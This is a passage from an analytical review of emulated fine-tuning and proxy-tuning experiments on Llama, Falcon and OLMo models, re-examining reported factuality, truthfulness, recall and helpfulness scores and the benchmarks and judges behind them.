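| Anthropic-HH, Llama 1 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Anthropic-HH, Llama 2 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Anthropic-HH, Falcon | 0.58 | −2.39 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| ELI5, Llama 1 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| ELI5, Llama 2 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
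| ELI5, Falcon | 0.58 | −1.53 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

Down-scaling scored higher than up-scaling on helpfulness in all six rows, and the two scores in each row add up to between 0.92 and 1.22. The sums did not have to be near 1, because only the gap in logits divides exactly between the two stages.

The results for factuality were less consistent. Up-scaling reduced errors in every row, and with Llama 2 on Anthropic-HH it made slightly fewer errors than the real 70B chat model. But with Llama 1 on ELI5, the order reversed, and down-scaling closed 79% of the gap in errors while up-scaling closed only 43%. In this family, on the more factual set of questions, taking the tuning difference from a larger model reduced errors more than using a larger base model did.

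For Falcon, adding the 180B model's tuning difference to the 7B base model produced more errors than the ordinary 7B chat model made, and the excess was 1.5 to 2.4 times the gap in errors between the small and large chat models. The published down-scaling average of 0.31 can be reproduced only by counting Falcon's two negative scores as zero. With their actual values, the average is −0.35. Leaving Falcon out gives 0.72 for up-scaling and 0.46 for down-scaling, a smaller lead for pretraining than the published 0.67 against 0.31.

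One reason to distrust the negative scores is that down-scaling ran at lower precision than up-scaling. Down-scaling needs the tuned and base 180B models at once, and the two didn't fit in the available memory, so Mitchell and colleagues ran them at 8 bits, which they say probably affected the quality of the text. Up-scaling needed only one 180B model, which they ran at 16 bits. The tuning difference is especially sensitive to rounding, because subtracting one network's scores from another's removes most of what they share but not their separate rounding errors.

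However, the same responses scored 0.67 and 0.64 on helpfulness, about as well as in the other families, so rounding can't have ruined them. Fine-tuning may instead have taught the 180B model to give detailed, confident answers that the 7B base model lacked the knowledge to fill in correctly. Gudibande and colleagues had seen something similar in models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Or the two Falcon chat models may have made nearly the same number of errors, which would make the denominator of the normalised score tiny and a modest increase in errors look enormous. We would need the raw error counts to tell which explanation is right, but the paper gives only the normalised scores for Falcon.

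### How much is noise?

The bars in the paper have no error margins, so the chance variation in the scores has to be estimated. If errors fall on responses independently and at random, then with 256 responses and an average of 0.6 errors each, the difference between two systems has a standard error of about 0.07. For Llama 2 on ELI5, the paper plots errors per response on an axis running from 0.5 to 0.9, so the gap between the two chat models is at most about 0.4. Dividing 0.07 by 0.4 gives an uncertainty of at least 0.17 on the normalised scale. The actual uncertainty could be larger, because errors tend to cluster in a few bad responses, or smaller, because all the systems answered the same prompts.

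By this estimate, the difference between 0.64 and 0.34 in that row is suggestive but not conclusive on its own. The 1.04 on Anthropic-HH is not evidence that up-scaling beats direct tuning. The evidence that larger base models reduce errors is that the difference is in the same direction in all six rows, which is unlikely to be luck.

The truncation test, which tried out the remedy for exploding ratios, provides a check on this estimate. These are its full results for each share of probability that kept the ratio:

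| Share of probability | Errors per prompt | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| no truncation | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

With 256 responses averaging 0.3 errors each, chance alone would produce differences of about 0.05 between settings. The largest difference from no truncation in the table is about that size, so the modest gain at 0.95 may be due to chance.

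### Can GPT-4 count factual errors?

To validate the judge, the researchers took responses to 100 ELI5 questions from a separate model, Falcon-40B-instruct. They chose it because GPT-4 found an error in about half of its responses. Crowd workers also counted the errors. Since people divide text into facts differently, the researchers compared the judgments only on whether a response contained any error.

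GPT-4 and the crowd workers agreed on 61% of the responses, not much more than the 50% expected if both had guessed at random. The researchers themselves then examined 30 of the disagreements and found that GPT-4 was right in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 percentage points. They conclude that GPT-4 is considerably more accurate than crowd workers with limited time.

This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 was more accurate than the workers, but weaker evidence of how accurate it was. If the 77% figure holds for all the disagreements, GPT-4 alone was right on about 30% of the responses and the workers alone on about 9%. They gave the same label on the remaining 61%, and nobody checked whether it was correct. If GPT-4 and the workers erred independently, GPT-4 would have been right about 86% of the time and the workers about 65%. If both tended to accept the same plausible falsehoods,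 GPT-4 would have been less accurate than that.

GPT-4's judgments would skew the comparison if it overlooked more errors in one kind of text than in another. It might, for example, miss more errors in answers written in the polished style of a large chat model, which down-scaling is meant to reproduce. The validation used responses from a single model, so it couldn't detect this kind of bias. Overlooking the same share of errors for every system would matter little. If GPT-4 missed a third of every system's errors, every count would shrink by a third and the normalised scores would not change.

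### Amplifying the scale difference

Up-scaling has the same result as correcting a small tuned model with the scale difference. The ICLR version includes experiments that exaggerate the correction by a factor $\gamma$:

$$t+\gamma\,(B-b)$$

At $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary up-scaling. Mitchell and colleagues tried larger values of $\gamma$ with Llama 2 on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems with automatic tests.

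| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 7B chat | 12.8% |
| 70B base | 20.7% |
| Up-scaled, factor 1 | 22.0% |
| Up-scaled, factor 1.2 | 24.4% |
| Up-scaled, factor 1.5 | 25.6% |
| 70B chat | 28.0% |

Ordinary up-scaling closes 61% of the gap between the two chat models, and up-scaling with a factor of 1.5 closes 84%. But the 70B base model closes 52% without any tuning. So most of ordinary up-scaling's gain over the 7B chat model on these problems was already available from the large base model alone. There are no results for an untuned model in the experiments on factuality and helpfulness, so we can't make the same calculation for factual errors.

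Larger factors also reduced factual errors on ELI5, to nearly the level of the 70B chat model. Helpfulness declined too, but stayed above that of the 7B chat model. One interpretation is that as the factor grows, the large base model's knowledge has more influence and the style from fine-tuning has less. But a system that simply made fewer claims would show the same pattern.

Up-scaling greatly changes the small chat model's probabilities at only a few tokens in a response and leaves the rest nearly the same. Mitchell and colleagues show this for an answer about the calories in a cup of chopped cauliflower. One large change is at a digit of the calorie figure, which is a matter of fact. The other is at the word "weight" in a caveat, where up-scaling made "fresh" less likely, which is mostly a matter of wording. One example isn't enough to establish how often the changes concern facts, but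 it shows that the scale difference isn't purely a correction of facts.

Because the two systems agree so often, the small chat model can generate several tokens ahead and the base models can check them all at once. This technique, called speculative decoding, raised the speed on ELI5 from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second, compared with 9.3 for the 70B chat model alone.

The researchers mixed the tuning differences of their helpful and harmless 7B models, and changing the mixture produced a smooth trade-off between the two qualities. Using the 70B base model gave more helpfulness at the same rate of harmful responses. This experiment didn't measure factuality.

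### Other explanations for fewer errors

The up-scaled systems made fewer errors per response, but this may be because they said less, not because they knew more. If one claim in ten is false in two systems, and one makes nine claims per response and the other six, they average 0.9 and 0.6 errors. That is a reduction of a third with no difference in accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues don't rule this out, because they don't report the length of responses, the number of claims or the share of claims that were false. Up-scaled responses were more helpful than the small chat model's in all six rows, which is evidence against the extreme case of nearly empty answers. But the gain was only 0.09 for Llama 1 on ELI5, and a shorter answer can be more helpful as well as safer. Dividing the errors by the number of claims, as FActScore does, would have tested directly whether shorter responses explain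 the reduction.

Refusals raise a similar problem on Anthropic-HH, where some prompts invite harmful answers. A model that refuses makes no factual errors, and GPT-4 was told not to score a model that complies with an unethical request. Part of the difference between systems could therefore come from which prompts they refused, but the paper gives no refusal rates. The token-by-token formula also passes on the small chat model's tendency to abstain, which would make an up-scaled system look more factual on this measure.

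Sampling at temperature 1.0 could also affect the results. If two models both prefer the right city, one with a probability of 90% and the other with 60%, neither makes a mistake under greedy decoding. At temperature 1.0, the first is wrong 10% of the time and the second 40%. If a larger base model mainly sharpens the distribution without changing which answer comes first, this experiment would show a large improvement in factuality that wouldn't appear under greedy decoding. The improvement would be real, because greater confidence in correct answers is a kind of knowledge, but it would depend heavily on the choice of sampler.

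Sampling from the full vocabulary also allows thousands of tokens that are individually very unlikely. If these have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a 200-token response will contain two of them on average, and one is enough to make a date or name wrong. Combining three networks could raise or lower this combined probability. Sampling these tokens might have contributed to the high error counts of the down-scaled Falcon system, with its 8-bit scores. The truncation test can't settle this, because it changes how much the base models reweight unlikely tokens but still allows those tokens to be sampled. Repeating the four-way comparison with greedy decoding would have been more informative, but Mitchell and colleagues don't report doing so.

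Because there is no 65B Vicuna model, a score of 1 in the Llama 1 family stands for the 33B Vicuna model, while up-scaling uses the 65B base model. This should favour up-scaling, which has more pretraining scale than the model it is trying to match. Yet the Llama 1 result on ELI5 is the one in which up-scaling did worse than down-scaling. For down-scaling, the base model to subtract should also have 33B parameters, but the paper lists only the 7B and 65B versions. If the researchers subtracted the 65B model, their tuning difference would include a step down in pretraining scale, which should have made the down-scaled answers less accurate. So neither mismatch explains why down-scaling did so well on ELI5, and the paper doesn't explain it either.

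That leaves Llama 2 as the only family with matching sizes and no 8-bit models. Its results agree with the headline claim on both sets of prompts, with 1.04 against 0.40 on Anthropic-HH and 0.64 against 0.34 on ELI5. This is decent support for the claim, though it comes from one pair of chat models with one fine-tuning history.

### The effect of fine-tuning itself

Even if none of these alternatives is correct, the experiment only partly answers where factuality comes from. It supports the claim that a larger base model reduces errors when the tuning difference stays the same, but it does not test whether fine-tuning affects factuality, because all four systems include some fine-tuning.

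A fuller version of the earlier example shows how much this can matter. With invented numbers, suppose the average errors per response are:

| | Errors per response |
|---|---|
| Small base | 1.6 |
| Small tuned | 0.8 |
| Large base | 1.3 |
| Up-scaled | 0.6 |
| Large tuned | 0.5 |

Up-scaling scores 0.67, the same as the published average, so the scale of pretraining can be credited with about two thirds of the 0.3-error difference between the small and large tuned models. Fine-tuning removed 0.8 errors at each size, more than twice that difference. The normalised score depends only on the three systems that include fine-tuning. If their error counts stayed the same, the score would too, even if fine-tuning had removed no errors or had added some.

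Two papers give direct evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's factuality without changing its size. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (2024) reports higher scores on FActScore and TruthfulQA after training Llama models for factuality. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) finds that fine-tuning on facts already well stored in the base model makes the model more factual.

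The down-scaling results are hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning only changes a model's style. In the two Llama families, a larger model's tuning difference closed between 31% and 79% of the gap in errors while the base model stayed at 7B. But the larger model may have learned the facts behind this improvement in pretraining. Its tuning difference comes from two large networks that process the question and the answer so far, and everything they learned in pretraining can influence which tokens the difference makes more likely. A down-scaled Llama 2 system has a 7B base model, but it also runs two 70B networks at every token. The experiment therefore separates the base model's scores from the tuning difference more cleanly than it separates pretraining from fine-tuning.

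Mitchell and colleagues list among their contributions "clear experimental justification" for the claim that scaling pretraining improves factual knowledge. Their measurements only justify a claim about errors in free-form answers, which is still useful to anyone who wants a small chat model to make fewer errors. To show that the up-scaled model can draw on more factual knowledge, they would need to test it on questions with known answers, where a model can't improve its score by leaving things out.

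## How proxy-tuned models score on truthfulness and recall

Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on questions with known answers in January 2024. Using Llama 2, they added the difference between the 7B chat and base models to the 13B and 70B base models. Unlike Mitchell and colleagues, they used greedy decoding in most tests.

In the most surprising result of "Tuning Language Models by Proxy", the proxy-tuned 70B model beat Meta's 70B chat model on TruthfulQA. The paper suggests that guiding a model at decoding time may preserve its knowledge better than changing its parameters does. Whether the result supports this depends on what TruthfulQA measures.

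### What a truthfulness score rewards

Lin and colleagues expected larger models to make fewer mistakes in multiplication, for example, but to repeat more popular misconceptions. They called the second effect inverse scaling and found it in GPT-3:

| GPT-3 model | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3B | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7B | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
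| 175B | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175B, with an instruction to be truthful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

The share of true answers fell by almost half from the smallest model to the largest. But many of the smallest model's true answers were empty or irrelevant, and the share of all answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with model size. Larger models also gave more false answers that sounded informative.

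To check that odd wording wasn't to blame, the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. GPT-3 wrongly said fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly said chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Larger models did better on these control questions. The researchers had also discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, leaving 437 screened questions. This screening made that model look worse, but it also scored below the smallest model on the 380 questions they hadn't screened.

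The last row of the table shows why a truthfulness score is not a reliable measure of knowledge. The 175B model had an instruction to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. The instruction nearly tripled its true answers but did not change its parameters, where its knowledge is stored. Answers that were both true and informative rose by only 3 points.

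The models that Liu and colleagues used don't show inverse scaling. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of true and informative answers rose from 33% for the 7B base model to 42% at 13B and 50% at 70B. Liu and colleagues used a different prompt and found that truthfulness alone also rose, from 56.9% at 13B to 60.0% at 70B. Lin and colleagues had already found that truthfulness rose with size again among the largest models in several newer families. Meta trained Llama 2 after TruthfulQA came out, so its training text could include the questions or discussions of the benchmark, which might explain why its larger models did better. Proxy-tuning therefore did not have to make up for a larger base model being less truthful than a small one.

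### The scores and the 88% figure

Besides TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues tested general requests (AlpacaFarm, where GPT-4 compares each response with one from an older OpenAI model), arithmetic word problems (GSM) and whether a model continues a list of hateful statements (ToxiGen). They ran TruthfulQA both with open-ended answers and as a multiple-choice test. The percentages for the 70B systems and the 7B chat model are:

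| | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| TruthfulQA, true | not reported | 60.0 | 92.3 | 85.8 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| GSM, correct | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, wins | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| ToxiGen, toxic (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

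Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closes 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and the 70B chat model. This is an average over five scores, leaving out the one for truth alone, and the results vary widely. Proxy-tuning closed about 53% of the gap on GSM, 65% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, 97% on AlpacaFarm, 100% on ToxiGen and 121% on open-ended TruthfulQA, where it outscored the chat model. The rounded scores in the table give an average of 87%, or 79% without open-ended TruthfulQA.

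The average also has a misleading starting point, because an untuned model does badly on these tests largely by not responding in the expected form. Given a word problem about a farmer's duck eggs, the 13B base model replied "$16" and stopped, while its proxy-tuned version worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, $18. Any chat model would close much of a gap like that. By the same calculation, the 7B chat model alone closes 76% of the gap between the 70B base and chat models, and adding the 70B base model raises this to 87%.

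### What the larger base model adds

Mitchell and colleagues avoided this problem by using a scale on which the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1. Liu and colleagues' results look different on that scale. The table below also includes an experiment in which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their own models for a single task, either GSM or TriviaQA. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, is their closest test of recall.

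| Test | 7B tuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, chat models | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 70% |
| GSM, chat models | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 31% |
| TruthfulQA multiple choice, chat models | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 27% |
| TruthfulQA open-ended, chat models | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | no gap to close |
| GSM, models tuned on GSM | 40.6 | 54.4 | 67.9 | 51% |
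| TriviaQA, models tuned on TriviaQA | 54.7 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 87% |

For the chat models, proxy-tuning gave nearly the reverse of the emulated fine-tuning result. Mitchell and colleagues found that a larger base model closed most of the gap in factual errors and about a third of the gap in helpfulness. In proxy-tuning, it closed 70% of the gap on AlpacaFarm, which measures something like helpfulness, and only 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. The AlpacaFarm figure is shaky because all three models beat the old OpenAI model more than 80% of the time, which leaves little room to tell them apart. The TruthfulQA results are stronger evidence. In the open-ended version, a small chat model alone achieved almost all the improvement over the untuned 70B model. Replacing the 7B base model with the 70B one added less than 4 points to the 7B chat model's score, and replacing the 13B base model added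 less than 1 point to the 13B chat model's.

The two experiments are compatible if truthfulness on TruthfulQA is different from factual accuracy in free-form answers. To avoid saying that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model needs to be less likely to repeat familiar claims, which fine-tuning can teach a model of any size. But it can't answer a TriviaQA question about the man behind the Chipmunks unless it has stored his name. On TriviaQA, the larger base model mattered much more, and the proxy-tuned 70B model scored within about a point of the directly tuned one.

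The TriviaQA experiment is also cleaner than the one with chat models, because Liu and colleagues trained every size on the same 88,000 questions. They scored the answers by exact match on some 11,300 others, enough to make chance differences small. Still, the evidence that the scale of pretraining improves recall comes entirely from the 70B model. The proxy-tuned 13B model scored 54.7%, the same as the tuned 7B model alone, while the directly tuned 13B model reached 58.9%. (An appendix gives 55.9% for the proxy-tuned 13B model and 59.5% for the directly tuned one.) Nearly doubling the size of the base model therefore added little or nothing to recall through proxy-tuning, even though the 13B model could do better when tuned directly.

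Some of the gains on TriviaQA also come from fine-tuning itself. The untuned 70B model scored 45.2%, lower than the tuned 7B model. This doesn't show that the 7B model contained more knowledge, because exact matching depends on how an answer is written, as with Natural Questions. Asked about the Chipmunks, the untuned 13B model ended the name with "Sr." and the proxy-tuned version left it out.

### Does proxy-tuning preserve knowledge?

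Liu and colleagues base their suggestion on the open-ended TruthfulQA scores. The reasoning is sensible, since fine-tuning changes the parameters in which a model has stored its facts and may damage some of them, while proxy-tuning leaves the large model's parameters unchanged.

The advantage over the 70B chat model is probably not chance. With 817 questions, the difference between two systems has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the proxy-tuned model led by 6.5 points on truthfulness. Nor did it win by declining to answer. Subtracting the published percentages from one another shows what kinds of answers each 70B system gave:

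| | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 53.9% | 6.1% | 40.0% |
| Proxy-tuned | 85.1% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Chat | 79.6% | 6.2% | 14.2% |

The proxy-tuned model gave about half as many false answers as the chat model and only 1 point more uninformative ones.

These labels come from automated judges, however. Liu and colleagues used fine-tuned GPT-3 models, following Lin and colleagues, whose truthfulness judge matched human labels on 96% of the largest GPT-3's usual short answers. Agreement fell to 80% when a prompt made GPT-3 write in the style of a blog post. The judge often mislabeled long answers that contained qualifications or mixed true and false statements, and the companion judge for informativeness tended to label long answers informative. Chat models write this kind of answer. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the proxy-tuned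 13B model gave an answer that began with "Hi there!", called the seeds a great source of nutrition, said they could cause bloating and gas, and ended with a summary. An error rate of several percent would matter little if it affected both systems equally, but their styles may differ enough that the judges make more errors on one than the other.

Even if the labels are right, lost knowledge is an odd explanation for the 70B chat model's lower score. The chat models scored 81.3% at 7B, 80.4% at 13B and 79.6% at 70B. These differences are within chance, but having much more stored knowledge didn't help the larger models on this test. The 70B chat model might have forgotten useful facts, or its fine-tuning might have left it slightly more willing to go along with a misleading question. Proxy-tuning would fix either problem, because it replaces the effect of the 70B model's own fine-tuning with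 the difference between the tuned and untuned 7B models.

The order reverses on the multiple-choice version, where the 70B chat model chose the true answer 68.3% of the time and the proxy-tuned model 59.2%, a difference well beyond chance. If direct tuning had damaged the chat model's knowledge of these subjects, we would expect it to do worse on this version also.

Multiple-choice TruthfulQA also has serious problems. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, describes a simple decision tree that could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice set without seeing the questions. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the benchmark's creators, explains that a model shown all the options at once can look for the odd one out. If three options describe different kinds of misfortune and the fourth says that nothing happens, a good test-taker will choose the fourth. Lin and colleagues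 scored each answer separately by its probability, but Liu and colleagues showed all the options together, usually one true answer and three false ones. The 70B chat model may therefore have done better partly because it was better at taking tests. The multiple-choice result still undermines the claim that proxy-tuning preserves more knowledge than direct tuning, but it is weak evidence for the opposite claim.

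TriviaQA is a better place to look for lost facts, and there the directly tuned 70B model did slightly better than the proxy-tuned one. An appendix adds an instructive comparison with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones:

| 70B system | TriviaQA |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 45.2% |
| Proxy-tuned | 62.7% |
| All parameters tuned | 63.1% |
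| Tuned with LoRA | 75.3% |

The LoRA result gives some support to the worry that ordinary fine-tuning damages stored facts. The model with all its parameters trained scored 12 points lower than the one whose original parameters stayed fixed. Such damage could explthe gap, but so could poorly chosen training settings. Proxy-tuning also leaves the 70B model's original parameters fixed, yet it did no better than full tuning. The 70B model could answer about three quarters of the questions after the right training, and adding the tuning difference from a 7B model brought out fewer of those answers. Keeping the large model's parameters fixed isn't enough if the tuning signal comes from a small model that has no information about which answers the large one has right.

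### The system prompt and the strength of tuning

The truthfulness scores don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning either, because Liu and colleagues gave the chat models an extra instruction from Meta. It told them to be helpful and honest, to explain why if a question made no sense instead of answering incorrectly, and not to share false information if they didn't know the answer. Liu and colleagues say it dramatically improved the chat models' performance. In the proxy-tuned system, the 7B chat model also received the instruction, but the 70B and 7B base models did not.

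This departs from the formula, in which all three networks process the same text. The difference that Liu and colleagues added to the 70B base model's logits therefore reflected both fine-tuning and an instruction. The instruction alone may account for part of the rise in truthfulness from 60.0% to 92.3%. Its effect can be large, as it was for GPT-3, though GPT-3 became more truthful mainly by abstaining. Testing the chat models without the instruction, or giving it to the base models too, would have shown how much of the rise came from fine-tuning.

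The instruction is less of a problem when comparing proxy-tuned and directly tuned models, because both involve a chat model that received it. But a 7B chat model might follow an instruction not to share false information more rigidly than a 70B one does, and proxy-tuning would then pass that rigidity on to the 70B base model.

Liu and colleagues also varied $\alpha$, the strength of the tuning difference, from 0.2 to 2. Truthfulness increased across this range. Informativeness peaked at 0.4 and then fell, perhaps because a little tuning helps a model address the question, while more makes it decline to answer.

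As $\alpha$ increased to twice the normal tuning strength, the proxy-tuned model kept becoming more truthful and less informative, as we would expect if much of its truthfulness came from cautious answers. A larger $\alpha$ gives the small model's tuning more influence relative to what the large model learned in pretraining. If the proxy-tuned model were truthful mainly because it retained the large base model's knowledge, its truthfulness should eventually have fallen.

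### Which tokens proxy-tuning changes

To see what proxy-tuning contributes, Liu and colleagues took each token generated by the proxy-tuned 13B model and subtracted its probability under the untuned 13B model from its probability under the proxy-tuned one. A large difference means that proxy-tuning made the token much more likely.

On GSM, Liu and colleagues compared the two sides of equations. In "10 + 8 = 18", the model has to decide what to add on the left side, while the right side has only one correct value. Proxy-tuning raised the probability of tokens on the left by 0.131 on average and those on the right by 0.056. They conclude that proxy-tuning contributes more to formulating reasoning steps than to producing factual statements.

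The difference is real, but it is weak evidence about factual recall. Once a model has written "10 + 8 =", an untuned 13B network probably already gives "18" a high probability. If that probability is 0.94, no method can raise it by more than 0.06. The left side of the equation has several reasonable continuations, which leaves more room for change. Completing a sum also doesn't test recall of stored facts about the world, such as a birthplace.

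For TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues listed the tokens whose probability rose the most. They were common words such as "Here", "There", "While", "provide" and "common", typically in phrases like "There is no scientific", "I cannot provide" and "is a common myth". This fits the idea that fine-tuning mainly affects style. However, the list includes only tokens that appeared at least 100 times in the responses. Most names, dates and numbers appear far less often, so the list would have consisted mainly of stylistic words even if tuning had also changed many facts.

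These stylistic words can decide whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question is true. Most questions invite a misconception, so a denial is often the right response. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit of cues that give away benchmark answers, finds that 25% of TruthfulQA's true reference answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) retested Llama 2 on TruthfulQA and marked as correct the 7B chat model's statement that there is no scientific evidence that your nose grows when you lie. To another question, the model replied that it was just an AI without personal opinions. Both answers are true, and neither requires much of the knowledge that a larger base model would add.

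Starting an answer with a denial can also help a model produce facts it learned in training. Suppose the large base model has learned both a popular myth and its correction, and the myth is more common in its training text. If the small chat model's tuning makes the answer begin with "There is no", the large model will probably continue with the correction. Changing one or two words would then be enough to turn a false answer into a true one, with the facts coming from the large model.

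Proxy-tuning changed the 13B base model's preferred token at 18.0% of positions on TruthfulQA, 17.3% on AlpacaFarm, 13.5% on GSM and 24.6% on ToxiGen, most often near the start of a response. But steering only the first few tokens had limited success, because the base model then tended to repeat itself endlessly. On a question about eating watermelon seeds, the untuned 13B model correctly began by explaining that the seeds aren't toxic and pass through the body. It then made up reader comments and repeated one of them until it reached the length limit.

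### When the tuning difference contains the knowledge

These results all come from general chat tuning or from training on a task's answer format. In two other experiments, Liu and colleagues used small models that had learned a lot of new material after their initial pretraining.

For programming, the small tuned model was a 7B version of Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code and then on Python. Each score is the percentage of problems for which at least one of ten sampled solutions works. CodexEval is another name for HumanEval, the set of Python problems that Mitchell and colleagues used. DS-1000 contains data-science problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow.

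| System | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B trained on code | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B base | 33.7 | 26.2 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 13B trained on code | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B base | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 70.7 | 50.6 |

Adding the small model's tuning difference greatly improved the 13B base model, but the combination did worse than the small tuned model alone on both CodexEval and DS-1000. With the 70B base model, the combination did slightly better than the small tuned model on CodexEval and slightly worse on DS-1000. Liu and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining doesn't help once a model has specialized in a domain. But the 13B model trained directly on code did much better than the 7B one on CodexEval, so size still mattered when the larger model was itself trained on code.

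Mitchell and colleagues had found the opposite on the same programming problems when they started from a general chat model, though they scored single attempts instead of the best of ten. They probably found this because ordinary chat tuning teaches little programming, so a larger base model has much to add. After extensive training on code, the small model already has most of what the larger base model could provide, and adding the scale difference mainly brings in the predictions of two networks that are worse at programming.

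In the other experiment, Liu and colleagues used a 7B model to pass recent news to GPT-3.5. They used 3,531 multiple-choice questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023. For each question, they collected ten articles through a Google search, and they trained a 7B Llama model on the articles. This is an easier test than a realistic update, because the articles were chosen to match the questions.

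Training raised the 7B model's accuracy from 28.4%, not much better than guessing among four options, to 37.2%. Although the 7B model was still much less accurate than GPT-3.5, proxy-tuning with it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, or about 80 more correct answers. The researchers report that this gain is statistically significant.

This is possible because proxy-tuning passes on only the change that training on the news articles made to the 7B model's predictions. The 7B model learned the facts entirely from its additional training, so the larger model's pretraining can't be the source of the improvement.

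The gain was only about a quarter of the 7B model's gain from the same training. GPT-3.5 may already have answered many of the questions correctly, through recall or guessing, and a small shift in log-odds won't correct a wrong answer that the model rates as much more likely than the right one. The experiment also has limited bearing on chat models, because training on news text resembles further pretraining more than it resembles chat tuning.

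## Later tests on newer models and other skills

The main experiments by Mitchell and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues used models from 2023 or earlier. No later paper appears to have repeated the four-way comparison of emulated fine-tuning with a measure of factuality, though a little-known one may exist. Chijiwa and colleagues also crossed model sizes but didn't test factuality. Other researchers have used the formula to get useful behaviour out of newer models. Their results show which abilities a small model's tuning difference can transfer, and a few of their benchmarks also depend on knowledge.

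### Combining models with different vocabularies

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines models with different vocabularies by converting each model's predictions about tokens into predictions about bytes. A byte is a unit of stored text, enough for one English letter. There are 256 possible bytes, and they are the same for every model.

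Asking a model for the next token works badly when the text stops partway through a word, because each text in its training data is split into tokens in only one way. After "Hello wor", the open model OLMo 2 1B gives the token "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, because "world" was always a single token in its training data.

The method instead considers every token sequence that the tokenizer could produce and that covers the text so far, where only the last token may run past the end. It groups these sequences by the next byte and adds up the probabilities in each group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text ends in "hypot" and the possible sequences lead to "hypothesis" (0.03), "hypothetical" (0.01) and "hypotenuse" (0.01). The next letter then has an 80% chance of being "h" and a 20% chance of being "e".

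Proxy-tuning can then combine the three models' scores for each byte. The conversion loses little accuracy. OLMo 2 1B needs 0.87 bits to encode a character after it and 0.85 before. Generating text is slower, though, because the sampler produces one byte at a time and an average token contains about 4.5 characters. The sampler also chooses a name's first letter before the formula has compared whole names, so the problem of choosing one token at a time remains, but with letters.

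### Llama 3.1 with a 1B model's tuning

Hayase and colleagues added the difference between the tuned and base versions of OLMo 2 1B to Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from Meta.

| Benchmark | Mainly tests | Llama 3.1 8B base | OLMo 2 1B tuned | Llama 3.1 8B proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | following instructions | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic word problems | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
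| MMLU | knowledge of academic subjects | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

In AlpacaEval 2, an automatic judge compares each response with a reference response and corrects for length. If the table is right, the larger base model added nothing to the small tuned model's score on this test, although Hayase and colleagues write that the proxy-tuned model consistently outperforms the small one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the larger base model added 24 points. Emulated fine-tuning showed a similar pattern, with a larger base model helping factuality more than helpfulness.

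The rise from 27.8 to 59.5 on MMLU probably doesn't reflect a large gain in knowledge. A score of 27.8 is barely better than guessing among four options, and Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, measured 66.8 for the same base model with a different prompt. Neither paper's MMLU prompt included examples. On GSM8K, where both papers' prompts included worked examples showing the expected kind of answer, the base model's scores were close (55.3 and 56.6). The base model in Hayase and colleagues' test therefore probably had the knowledge to answer many MMLU questions but didn't answer in the required form, and tuning from a 1B model fixed much of this.

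The 24-point lead over the small tuned model is better evidence that a large base model can keep much of what it learned in pretraining while a far smaller model from another family steers it. The small model had already been through the same instruction tuning, so most of its disadvantage probably comes from knowing less or reasoning less well. How much the large model loses is unclear, because Hayase and colleagues don't report results for a directly tuned Llama.

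The two base models also differ in training data as well as size. In a separate experiment that averaged the predictions of several small base models, OLMo 2 1B scored 53.5% on TriviaQA, while the larger Qwen3 1.7B scored 38.9%. Hayase and colleagues used TriviaQA only in that experiment, so their results include no test in which the proxy-tuned model had to recall an answer without seeing options.

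### Transferring long reasoning

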